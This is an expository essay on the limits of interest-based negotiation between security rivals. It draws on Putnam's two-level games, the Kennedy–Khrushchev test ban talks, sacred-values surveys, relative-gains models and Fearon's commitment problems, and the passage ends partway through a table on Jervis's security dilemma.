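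Provis (1996) argued in *Interests vs positions* that both "interest" and "position" are ambiguous. An interest can be what would help a party or what the party believes would help it. A position can be the demand a party makes in public or the course it will actually follow. Suppose a government demands 40 kilometres but would settle for 30. If its position is the 40 it demands, a negotiator who looks behind it may find only a bluff. If its position is the 30 it will insist on, the negotiator may find a fear that something other than distance could ease. A negotiator advised to "look behind the position" can't know from that advice which to expect.

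Agreeing on definitions removes this problem, but another of Provis's points is harder to answer. Positions matter for communication and for bargaining between groups, and a group that needs to stay united may adopt a position because its members can unite around it. Holding the position then serves an interest, so asking the group to set it aside and talk frankly about interests means asking it to give up one of them. A defender of the method can reply that unity is just another interest, and that the negotiator should look for another way to preserve it. That is fair in principle, but a cabinet that has agreed on one sentence after months of argument may have no other way to stay united.

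Later critics have mostly objected to how widely teachers apply the method. Martínez Reyes (2014), in *The False Promise of Principled Negotiations*, argued that it is not an all-purpose strategy, which is fairly close to what Fisher had conceded to McCarthy.

### Why a state has no single list of interests

Gerald Steinberg reviewed Fisher and Ury's book for the Naval War College in 1982 and pointed out that they write as if each party were one person, although states are complicated collective bodies. Walton and McKersie had already addressed this in their account of bargaining within each side. Putnam, who built on their work, suggested that people who use "the state" to mean a country's central decision-makers should treat it as a plural, as in "the state, they".

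Putnam's main example is the economic summit held in Bonn in July 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to try for 7 percent growth, and President Carter committed to freeing American oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that in each capital a powerful minority already wanted what the foreigners were demanding but couldn't get it past colleagues, so the deal was more than a trade across issues between three governments. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he was letting himself be pushed into a policy he liked. American negotiators occasionally invited other governments to put more pressure on Washington over oil imports.

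In early 1978, Germany's Finance Ministry and Chancellor's Office would have given different answers about what the country wanted, and Schmidt's public position was misleading about his own view. The summit changed which of the government's competing interests prevailed.

Putnam described this as a two-level game. Negotiators from different countries look for a deal with each other, and each also needs people at home to ratify it. He used "ratify" broadly, to cover both a vote in parliament and the informal consent of anyone able to block the deal. Ratification needn't be democratic. Japan's armed forces had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and a party leadership or a security service can play the same part elsewhere. Putnam called the set of all agreements that could pass at home a government's "win-set". A deal has to lie in both sides' win-sets, so there can be many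 deals that two leaders would accept but few or none that could pass in both countries.

In the pipeline example, the bargaining range ran from $30 million to $50 million a year. If the buyer's parliament must approve the contract and will not accept a fee above $40 million, the range shrinks to $30–40 million. This helps the buyer's government, because the deals ruled out are the ones that favoured the neighbour. But if parliament refuses anything above $25 million, no deal is possible.

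American negotiators know how to use the need for Senate ratification as leverage. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. If true, such a statement is some of the most useful information one side can give the other. But it may be a bluff, and the listener can't easily tell, even after the signing. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, where a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, where it can't get the deal ratified. A government that wants to defect voluntarily has good reason to make it look involuntary. Rivals already expect the worst of each other, so they can easily mistake a real failure to win Senate ratification for a trick.

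One might expect a government to need unity at home before it can make a deal abroad. Putnam showed with a small example that the opposite can be true. There are two possible agreements, A and B, and voters at home choose only between the agreement on the table and no agreement:

| Share of voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 45% | A, then no agreement, then B |
| 45% | B, then no agreement, then A |
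| 10% | B, then A, then no agreement |

Either agreement would pass with 55 percent, so the negotiator can accept whichever one the other country prefers. Now suppose 90 percent hold the first view and 10 percent the third. Agreement A would pass unanimously, but B would get only 10 percent. Because the country is more united, the negotiator can now accept only A.

Such domestic divisions helped at Bonn, but security rivals can't count on them. Putnam noted that in arms talks, people at home tend to want the same thing and disagree only about how much to risk for it. He doubted that they would criticize a negotiator for cutting the opponent's weapons too deeply. In such talks, hawks have no grievance that a foreign demand could satisfy, and the negotiator finds few silent allies on the other side.

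### Three inspections or seven

*Getting to Yes* uses the nuclear test ban talks under President John F. Kennedy as a warning about positions. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the book, the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year and the United States insisted on at least ten. The talks broke down over these numbers, although nobody had settled whether an inspection meant one person looking around for a day or a hundred people prying for a month.

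The book's logic is sound, as some invented figures show. Say that seismographs record N tremors a year that could be either earthquakes or bombs, that the treaty allows q inspections, and that an inspection at the right place has a chance d of finding proof. If the inspectors choose among the tremors at random, then

chance of catching one secret test = d × q / N

The number of inspections that the two governments were arguing about meant little until they knew how many tremors would go unexplained and how thorough each inspection would be. With 70 unexplained tremors and thorough inspections (d = 0.9), seven inspections give a 9 percent chance and three give about 4 percent. If the inspections are hurried (d = 0.3), seven give only 3 percent, so three thorough inspections would be worth more to the Americans than seven hurried ones. If better seismographs cut the unexplained tremors from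 70 to 30, three thorough inspections would give the same 9 percent as seven did before.

The account is historically inaccurate, though, because the American demand was not fixed at ten. Washington asked for 12 to 20 inspections in 1961, between eight and ten in the autumn of 1962, and seven by February 1963. It lowered the number partly because seismology had improved, as in the invented example. The Soviet Union offered three inspections in 1960 and withdrew the offer in 1961. On 19 December 1962, Premier Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy, again offering two or three, together with a few unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil.

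Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American proposal. In his letter, he said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. The following April, Khrushchev complained to a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had talked his Council of Ministers into accepting three and then looked foolish when the Americans asked for more. The trouble came partly from a position that nobody had stated clearly. If the Americans had put their figure in writing in October 1962, Khrushchev would have known what number they would accept before he persuaded his ministers to agree to three.

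The Americans also tried to discuss what an inspection would consist of, but Soviet negotiators refused to discuss this until the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. Their refusal had a purpose, even though it looks like the stubbornness that Fisher and Ury complained of. If they had first accepted a large inspection area and a long visit, they would have had nothing left to trade when the Americans came back to the number.

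The Soviet Union also feared espionage, and said so. It had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and keeping their locations secret was part of its protection. This made defining an inspection harder, because a wider search area and a longer stay raise d, which the Americans wanted, but also let inspectors see more of the country, which the Soviet leadership did not want. Some rules could help one side without hurting the other, such as having Soviet crews fly the inspectors to the site, but much of what helps inspectors find a bomb also helps them find other things.

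Both leaders also faced pressure at home. A treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could stop it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, opposed a complete ban because they thought the Soviet Union could cheat with small underground explosions and because they wanted to keep testing American weapons. More inspections might have eased their worry about cheating, but no inspection procedure could satisfy their wish to keep testing. Khrushchev told Cousins that his own scientists and generals were pressing him for more tests. In Putnam's terms, there may have been no number of inspections that Kennedy could get both Moscow and the Senate to accept, even though he and Khrushchev both seem to have wanted a treaty.

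An agreed definition of an inspection might have closed the gap between three and seven inspections, which was small by 1963, but it probably wouldn't have brought a complete test ban into force. Some of the people who could block a treaty wanted to keep testing, and an argument about the number of inspections suited them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 defines an inspection in detail, with a search area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, a team of up to 40 inspectors and a limit of 130 days. The US Senate still rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and its opponents argued both that others could cheat and that the United States might need to test again.

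Kennedy and Khrushchev did get a smaller agreement. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in ten days on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could watch for these from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Both publics strongly wanted to keep radioactive fallout out of milk and children's bones, and the treaty served that interest. It allowed underground tests as long as the debris stayed within the testing country's borders, so the two governments never had to agree on a number of inspections.

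Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for the test ban treaty by promising, among other things, an ambitious programme of underground tests. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of hawks and doves in American foreign policy, argues that dovish presidents can get around limits at home by making deals with other elites, and this looks like such a deal. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. But the deal gave up most of what a complete ban was meant to achieve, since both countries could go on developing new warheads, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

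The Americans and the British had already proposed almost the same limited treaty in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had turned it down. As with Sinai, a workable arrangement had been proposed before both governments were ready to accept it. The Cuban missile crisis and Moscow's worsening quarrel with China came in between, and both probably did more to change the Soviet answer than any new insight into interests.

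### When the position is the point

Asking why the other side holds a position does not always bring in new options. *Toward an Expanded "Canon" of Negotiation Theory* (Avruch, 2006) argued that the standard theory handles conflicts over identity and values badly because it takes a buyer and a seller as its model. The paper drew on a layered picture of conflict, with positions on top, then interests, then values that people learn from their society, and basic human needs at the bottom. Interest-based bargaining works in the top two layers, where people will exchange one thing for another. Someone who holds a piece of land sacred may have no further reason for refusing to give it up, and may take an offer to buy it as an insult.

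Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this on people living in such a conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises in question. The researchers first identified the "moral absolutists", who would refuse to trade the thing at stake however large the benefit to their people. This group made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about four in five of the refugees.

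The researchers then described imaginary peace deals. A random third of each group read a basic deal, another third read the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group considered two sets of deals, and these are the first:

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
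| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Two states; Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |

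The added benefit softened opposition among people who merely had a strong preference, as a negotiator would hope, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. The crudeness of offering money doesn't fully explain this reaction, because in the settlers' second set of deals the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war or terrorism. A negotiator who looked behind the settlers' position would have offered them just that kind of security.

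The symbolic concessions worked much better. They roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would feel intense anger and disgust at the deal, and that absolutist refugees would say they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of strong support for a violent response fell to a quarter. Ginges and colleagues had tried to write concessions that changed nothing practical. For example, the settlers' basic deal already kept all refugees out of Israel, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return gave Israel no further practical benefit. The concessions also did not make people more confident that anyone would carry out the deal. The absolutists were apparently responding to the other side also giving up something it held sacred.

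These are answers to a survey about imaginary deals. Judging by the sample sizes, only about 90 absolutist settlers read each version, and people who tell an interviewer that they would never trade something may trade it when they get a real offer. Earlier laboratory researchers suspected this and called such values "pseudosacred". *What Sustains Wars*, a later review by some of the same researchers, warns that trying to buy off devoted opponents could backfire, but acknowledges that ordinary calculation also plays a large part in struggles for power and resources.

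A foreign ministry can usually consider an offer of money without outrage, but it has to get its deals past people who may not. Ginges and colleagues note that Hamas won 57 percent of the seats in the 2006 Palestinian elections with 44 percent of the vote, against 41 percent for its rival Fatah. When margins are that thin, an added payment that enrages a committed minority can make a deal harder to ratify even if it wins over some of the undecided. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders on both sides to compare them with their publics, and looked for ways to recast sacred values so that people could accept an agreement without feeling they had sold those values.

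Weapons, like holy places, can acquire this status. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Scott Atran, one of the researchers, as reporting the same backfire among Iranians over their country's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no religious meaning. A rival that offers to pay a country to give up such a programme may think it is addressing an economic interest. But people who have come to see the programme as a national right are likely to feel that the rival is putting a price on it, and a larger offer may only make them angrier.

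## When each side wants to be stronger than the other

When a negotiator keeps asking a government why it wants a naval base, the answers can bring in new options, such as the grain stores in the earlier example. But the government might also answer that the base would make it stronger than the other state. If the other state wants a base for the same reason, more options won't help, because even if both get bases, they can't both be the stronger one.

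When each side wants to be stronger than the other, their interests are incompatible even though their positions are compatible. This is the central criticism of using principled negotiation between security rivals, since Fisher and Ury hoped to find compatible interests beneath incompatible positions.

### Why a state would want an advantage

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that wars happen because nothing prevents them. A shopkeeper who fears a neighbour can call the police, but states have no government above them. In Waltz's view, as described by John Mearsheimer, a fellow realist, in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), states mainly want to survive. Each will therefore try to be somewhat more powerful than its potential rivals, which gives it the best chance of survival but no guarantee. Mearsheimer himself went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*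 (2001), arguing that great powers seek as much power as they can get. Even if two rivals each want only the modest lead Waltz describes, they cannot both have it.

Joseph Grieco applied this reasoning to agreements in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state may turn down an agreement that would make it richer, even if nobody would break it, because its partner would gain more and could later turn the difference into military or bargaining power. He thought other scholars had overlooked this obstacle. They held that cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation between states and that international institutions could help states overcome it.

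Under Waltz's argument, a negotiator can still ask why each side wants to be stronger. His states want an advantage in order to survive, and two states can both survive. A sea power and a land power might each feel safe enough if each had the advantage where it most feared attack. But if neither government can think of any way to be safe except by being stronger overall, their shared interest in survival does little to help them agree, because they can't both be stronger.

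### How much rivalry an agreement can withstand

Most states presumably fall somewhere between ignoring a rival's gains and resenting every dollar of them. A little algebra shows how much it matters where they fall. Let a and b be what parties A and B gain from an agreement, compared with having no agreement. Let r, the weight on the rival's gain, be how much of the rival's gain each party counts as its own loss, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Then

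Value to A = a − r × b

Value to B = b − r × a

A accepts only if a is greater than r × b, which means that a/b must be greater than r. B accepts only if b is greater than r × a, which means that a/b must be less than 1/r. So both accept only if

r < a/b < 1/r

In the pipeline example, the buyer and its neighbour had $20 million a year to divide, and any fee between $30 million and $50 million suited both. That assumed neither minded what the other gained. If they do mind, the bargaining range shrinks towards the middle:

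| Weight on the rival's gain (r) | Splits that both accept | Pipeline fees that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any split that leaves both better off | $30 million to $50 million |
| 0.5 | Between 1:2 and 2:1 | $36.7 million to $43.3 million |
| 0.9 | Between 47:53 and 53:47 | $39.5 million to $40.5 million |
| 1 | None | None |

At r = 1, A's value is a − b and B's is b − a, so each side dislikes any deal the other likes. An even split leaves both indifferent, so neither has a reason to agree to it.

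Even quite hostile rivals can meet this condition. A state that counts half of its rival's gain as its own loss will still sign an agreement that gives the rival nearly twice its own gain. But demanding a larger share is riskier when the other side is hostile. In the trade over the fishing ground and the customs revenue, A could hold out for a split of 8.5 points to 6. B would refuse that split if its r exceeded about 0.71, and A would lose 8 points by trying to gain another half point.

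Rivalry also makes acceptable agreements less attractive. The values the two sides place on an agreement add up to (1 − r) × (a + b), so at r = 0.9 an agreement that brings each side $10 million is worth only $1 million to each. A small risk of cheating could then outweigh that benefit.

The two sides needn't be equally hostile. If A's r is 0.9 and B's is 0, A insists on at least 47 percent of the total, while B will accept any gain. B's lack of envy weakens its bargaining position. Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they mind the other side's gains.

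Grieco had his own formula for the value a state puts on an agreement:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. It looks different from the rule above but describes the same preferences. Multiplying it out gives U = (1 + k)V − kW, and dividing by 1 + k, which changes no choice between agreements, gives V − [k/(1 + k)]W. So

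r = k/(1 + k)

A k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and a k of 9 to an r of 0.9. r stays below 1 however large k becomes, so a state that follows Grieco's formula will always accept an even split of a real gain. His argument shows why rivals reject lopsided agreements, but it doesn't rule out balanced ones.

The formula also implies that a state can prefer a loss if its rival loses more. Suppose a trade embargo would cost A 1 and its rival 3. A's value is −1 − r × (−3), or 3r − 1, which is positive once r exceeds 1/3, so A would impose the embargo. At r = 0.5, A would do so even though it would be indifferent to an agreement that gave it 1 and its rival 2. If both states reason this way, each can keep choosing measures that it regards as victories while both become poorer.

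### What people say about a rival's gains

*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) retells an Eastern European folk tale about this kind of choice. God offers a peasant called Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets double. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. By the arithmetic above, this wish makes sense only if Vladimir's r is more than 0.5.

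To see how many people want a trading partner to lose, Mutz and Kim asked 2,350 Americans in December 2013 about an imaginary trade policy. In one version, both the United States and its partner gained jobs. In another, the United States gained as many jobs but the partner lost some. Average support was practically the same, at 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale. But people who liked hierarchy between groups preferred the version in which the partner lost jobs, while people who disliked hierarchy preferred the one in which both countries gained. Half of the sample had earlier said that trade helps employment in other countries and hurts it in America, or the reverse. They also preferred the version in which the partner lost jobs.

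Some of this may be a mistake about the facts. Mutz and Kim found that people thought the United States had gained more when the partner lost jobs, even though the American gain was the same. Thompson and Hastie found a similar error in the laboratory, where bargainers assumed that whatever was good for the other person was bad for themselves.

Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, noticed another difficulty. A policy that hurts the partner increases America's relative gain, but it also makes decent people uncomfortable, and the two effects could cancel out. They tested the effects separately in a survey of 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war with China. Among people who read that removing import limits would benefit both Americans and Chinese, support fell from 4.40 to 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 6 when they also read that the Chinese would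 gain significantly more. With an unnamed country in place of China, support fell by only 0.29, which could be due to chance.

Others read that import limits would help Americans and hurt the Chinese. Hearing that Chinese losses would exceed American gains lowered support from 3.39 to 2.82, and the drop was 0.80 with the unnamed country. If people simply wanted the largest possible lead, support should have risen.

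So on average these people disliked falling behind China but did not want to pull ahead by hurting it. Grieco's formula can't describe these preferences unless it is changed so that k applies only when the rival gains more. Under the changed formula, a state accepts and refuses the same mutually beneficial agreements as before, because the original formula made it refuse only when it was getting the smaller share. But it won't give up 1 to make its rival lose 3. An observer who sees only which mutually beneficial agreements a state refuses therefore can't tell whether it fears being left behind or wants its rival to suffer.

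Some people seem willing to pay for a rival's loss. In *Jealousy of Trade*, Imas, Madarász and Sarsons (2025) let Americans bid for an object made for the study, under rules that might bar one, two or three other people from buying it. They classified people as having "exclusionary preferences" if they bid more when three others might be barred than when only one might be. Then they asked 1,500 respondents about a 15 percent tariff that would raise prices at home. People with exclusionary preferences were 12.3 percentage points more likely to support it. The gap almost vanished when respondents read that the foreign country would find another buyer and suffer no harm.

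This is good evidence that the harm itself attracted some supporters, but it has little to do with security, since the effect was about as large for Canada as for China. In a smaller survey of 201 people, Imas and colleagues asked whether the United States should keep its living standards well above China's even if goods became more expensive. People with exclusionary preferences were 11 points more likely to agree, but the difference was not statistically significant.

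These are opinions about jobs and prices, and nobody has measured a defence ministry's r in the same way. Trade between states is rougher evidence. Yeung and Quek cite a 1993 finding by Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them. Governments apparently mind a partner's gains less when they expect that partner to fight on their side, although allies might also trade freely for other reasons, such as similar political systems.

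### More than two states

The political scientist Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. If A and B reach an agreement and B gains more, A falls behind B but moves ahead of every other state.

A simple version of this has A compare its gain with the average gain of all m other states. Only B gains anything from the agreement, so the average is b/m. B makes the same comparison, and the condition becomes

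r/m < a/b < m/r

With four other states and r = 0.9, both sides accept any split between about 1:4.4 and 4.4:1. Even at r = 1, they accept any split between 1:4 and 4:1, whereas two states alone would find no split acceptable to both.

This argument is convincing for a customs agreement among a dozen countries of similar size, but much weaker for two states that plan for war mainly against each other. If A gives 80 percent of its attention to B and divides the rest among the others, an r of 0.9 falls only to 0.72. For the United States or the Soviet Union in 1962, gaining on third countries such as Belgium would have done little to make up for falling behind the other.

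Other states also matter because they can often supply what A refuses to. B's gain, b, is only what B would get beyond its no-deal alternative. If B can buy nearly the same machine from a third country, A loses the whole profit by refusing to sell, while B loses very little. A state that cares about relative gains should then want to make the sale. But if A is the only seller, b may be very large.

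### When strength can be used

Robert Powell challenged the assumption that states have a fixed preference for relative gains in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In his model, each state cares only about its own wellbeing. Two states first decide whether to cooperate. Either may then attack, and it is more likely to win if it has gained more than the other. If the expected losses from fighting are small enough to make an attack tempting, each state has to worry about uneven gains. If they are so large that neither would attack, the states can cooperate even when one gains more, although their preferences are the same in both cases.

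Grieco's k can be rebuilt along these lines, more crudely than in Powell's model:

k = chance of a conflict × shift in the odds per $1 billion of relative gain × value of what they would fight over, in billions

Suppose two states have a 20 percent chance of one day fighting over something worth $500 billion. Grain sales probably do little for an army, so suppose each $1 billion of relative gain from them improves the odds of winning by 0.1 percentage points. Then k = 0.2 × 0.001 × 500 = 0.1, and r is about 0.09. Each $1 billion of relative gain from jet engines might improve the odds by 2 percentage points, which makes k 2 and r about 0.67. The two governments should then accept a very uneven grain deal but haggle bitterly over engines. If the chance of conflict falls to 1 percent, k for engines drops to 0.1, and they should be no harder to negotiate than grain was at 20 percent.

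On this account, r depends on the subject and the situation, and negotiators can sometimes lower it. The Sinai annex probably lowered it by making Egypt's other gains from peace less useful for attacking Israel.

Relative gains still matter under Powell's argument. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post that recommends his work, uses a dispute between India and China to show that when two sides divide something fixed, more for one always means less for the other, however much goodwill follows. The threat of mutual destruction makes war between two nuclear states very unlikely, but the stronger one may still get better terms in a dispute without any fighting.

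### Evening out the split

If an agreement fails because one side gains too much, that side can pay some of it back. Suppose opening a mountain pass to trade would bring A $1 billion a year and B $5 billion, and r is 0.5 for both. A refuses, because 1 − 0.5 × 5 is negative. But if B pays A $1.5 billion, A ends up with 2.5 and B with 3.5, and both accept. In general, B has to pay more than

(r × b − a)/(1 + r)

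which is $1 billion here and would be about $1.84 billion at r = 0.9. As long as r is below 1 and the agreement creates a real gain, some payment will work, because both sides accept an even split. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes a similar point about disputes that seem impossible to divide. They usually involve several issues, so states can normally add a payment or link them to something else.

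However, the payment has to make up for the kind of loss the agreement causes. Suppose the agreement would also give B a sensor that can find A's submarines, which A relies on to deter an attack. If B offers cash and A can quickly buy quieter submarines with it, the cash is a fair replacement. But if new submarines take fifteen years to build, A will be exposed in the meantime, however much B pays. B could offer to share the sensor or give up some of its anti-submarine ships, but that would hand back the advantage that may have been its main reason for wanting the agreement.

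When one European state gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the others expected to gain some too. Fearon interprets this practice, known as "compensation", as a way for a state that had grown stronger to give its rivals less reason to attack. American aid after Camp David also compensated Israel partly with military power, since most of Israel's share was military credit. Because the aid came from a third country, Egypt did not have to pay for its rival's weapons.

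Compensation can't make an agreement acceptable to both sides if its only effect is to make one stronger relative to the other. Whatever strength one side gains, the other loses, so the agreement creates no surplus that could compensate the loser and still leave the winner better off.

### Promises a stronger state won't keep

Even a fair split can fail if the agreement has to last. Fearon argued that because fighting destroys lives and property, two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting and then dividing what remains. He asked why sensible leaders sometimes don't reach one. Part of his answer is that they hide information from each other. Another part is that a state can't always bind itself to keep a bargain, which he calls a commitment problem.

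Suppose A and B both claim a province that yields $1 billion a year. They value each future year 10 percent less than the one before it, so owning the province for good is worth $10 billion today. A war would cost each of them $2 billion, and the winner would keep the province. A is growing, so its chance of winning a war is 30 percent this year and 70 percent from next year on.

War this year is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = $1 billion to A and 0.7 × 10 − 2 = $5 billion to B. If they agreed to split the revenue permanently, with 40 percent for A and 60 percent for B, A would have $4 billion and B $6 billion, so both would prefer this to war.

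But next year war will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = $1 billion to B. A can then demand 90 percent of the revenue, and B will do no better by fighting. B can foresee this. Even if A offers B all of this year's revenue, B gets $1 billion now and a tenth of the revenue in every later year, worth $0.9 billion today. The total of $1.9 billion is less than the $5 billion B would get from fighting at once, so B attacks, and both sides lose a settlement they would have preferred.

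Neither state in this example minds the other's gain for its own sake, so r is 0. They also know each other's interests perfectly, so they would learn nothing new by asking why, listening or drawing up Fisher's charts. A might sincerely promise to keep to 40 percent, but nobody could enforce the promise next year.

B may fear falling behind A even if it doesn't expect A to attack. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled most of the Gulf's oil could have demanded a great deal from countries that needed it. So a state could still have reason to worry about falling behind even if nuclear weapons made an attack unthinkable.

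The size and speed of the change matter a lot. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several situations that scholars had treated separately. In the example, B would keep the peace if A's chance of winning rose from 30 to only 35 percent next year and stayed there, because generous terms this year would make up for the later loss. It would also do so if the rise from 30 to 70 percent took six years, in suitable steps, since A could compensate B along the way. A therefore has a reason to limit its own growth, or to transfer some of its new strength to B, if B can see this and A can't reverse it.

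Fearon's main historical example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be much stronger and that Russia would then push harder in the Balkans, where it could endanger Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doesn't claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growth mostly made them more willing to risk war.

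Better knowledge of a rival's aims can even make war more likely. Powell points out that in the 1930s Britain made concessions to Germany partly because it didn't know how much Hitler wanted. By August 1939 Britain was much more certain of the interest behind the German demands, and was unwilling to satisfy it. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

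A commitment problem can also arise between states of equal strength if striking first is a large advantage. Suppose whichever state attacks first has an 80 percent chance of winning the province. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = $6 billion to either state. A settlement would have to give each at least $6 billion to make both prefer peace, but the province is worth only $10 billion. Both would still be better off splitting it than fighting, but each would be tempted to break the agreement with a surprise attack, and a state that had lost everything could not retaliate later. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. Even the European leaders of July 1914 had lived with the same weapons for years without concluding that someone was bound to attack. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder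 to solve.

Keeping the peace can be expensive too. Fearon's later article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), argues that the status quo is worth less to a state when it has to arm to deter its neighbours. In the example, if A and B each had to spend $250 million a year on deterrence forever, the peace would be worth $5 billion to them combined. A war that ended the need for those weapons would cost them $4 billion and leave them $6 billion. An agreement that let both arm less could therefore be worth a lot even if it didn't change their relative strength.

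The problem is hardest to avoid when the two sides are bargaining over something that would make either of them stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small Finnish islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. It also wanted to move the mainland border further from the city, and offered Finland about twice as much land elsewhere in return. Finland refused, even though a secure Leningrad and an independent Finland sound like compatible interests. The Finns believed that Stalin would use the new positions to press them for more, as he had just done to the Baltic states, and the forest he offered in exchange would not have helped them resist. The Soviet Union invaded that November.

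Once Soviet troops were on the Finnish islands, Finland would have had only Stalin's word that he would not ask for more. Israel ran a similar risk in giving up Sinai, but the limits on Egyptian tanks there gave it some protection even if Egypt later changed its mind.

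## Telling fear from ambition

Finland's government could not tell whether Stalin wanted its islands to protect Leningrad or to prepare a larger demand, and the right response depended on which it was. A state that wants strength out of fear will settle for less once it feels safe. In the algebra of relative gains, making war less likely lowers the weight (r) that a fearful state puts on its rival's gain. But a state may also want to dominate its neighbours, or may like being first. Its r will then stay high however safe it feels, and a rival that makes concessions to reassure it will get nothing in return.

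Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, summarised a theory built on this distinction in the university magazine GW Research (2011), calling ambitious states "greedy" and frightened ones "security-seeking". In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military strength and showing resolve. Treating a frightened state this way may only frighten it more. Mistaking ambition for fear is also harmful. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) says that British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War.

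Most governments probably act from both fear and ambition, and their own officials may not separate the two. Jervis quotes a French diplomat who wrote in 1930 that security meant the world's respect and the nation's grandeur as well as safe borders. A state that defines security so broadly will clash with any other state that does the same.

### How two frightened states come to compete

States that want only safety can still end up in an arms race, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis called this the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but before the First World War, Britain could not protect its shipping without a navy that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

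When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British took it as a threat. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, pointed out that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its fleet against Britain, but thinks the British tended to forget that the Royal Navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

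The dilemma gets worse when a government doesn't notice it. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator, who compared the new NATO treaty to a law against burglary, that only a nation planning an attack had cause to fear it. A government that reasons this way will take any objection to its weapons as a sign of aggressive intent, although the objector may only be afraid.

### Attack, defence and the four cases

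In Jervis's account, the strength of the dilemma depends on whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it, and on whether observers can tell forces for attacking from forces for defending.

Whether attack or defence has the advantage can determine whether an arms race slows or escalates. Suppose two states, A and B, have forces that can be used for either attack or defence, and A buys another $100 million of them. If 50 cents of defence cancels a dollar of attack, B can restore its safety with $50 million. A then responds with $25 million, and the rounds keep shrinking until the two have spent about $200 million in total. If it takes $1.50 of defence to cancel a dollar of attack, B needs $150 million, A then needs $225 million, and the rounds keep growing until one of them runs out of money.

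Being able to tell the forces apart can stop the race at the start. If B answers A's tanks with forts that can't move, A has no reason to answer the forts. The two variables together produce four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers can't tell the forces apart** | A satisfied state has to arm like an aggressor, and striking first pays | States alarm each other, but all of them may be able to feel fairly safe |
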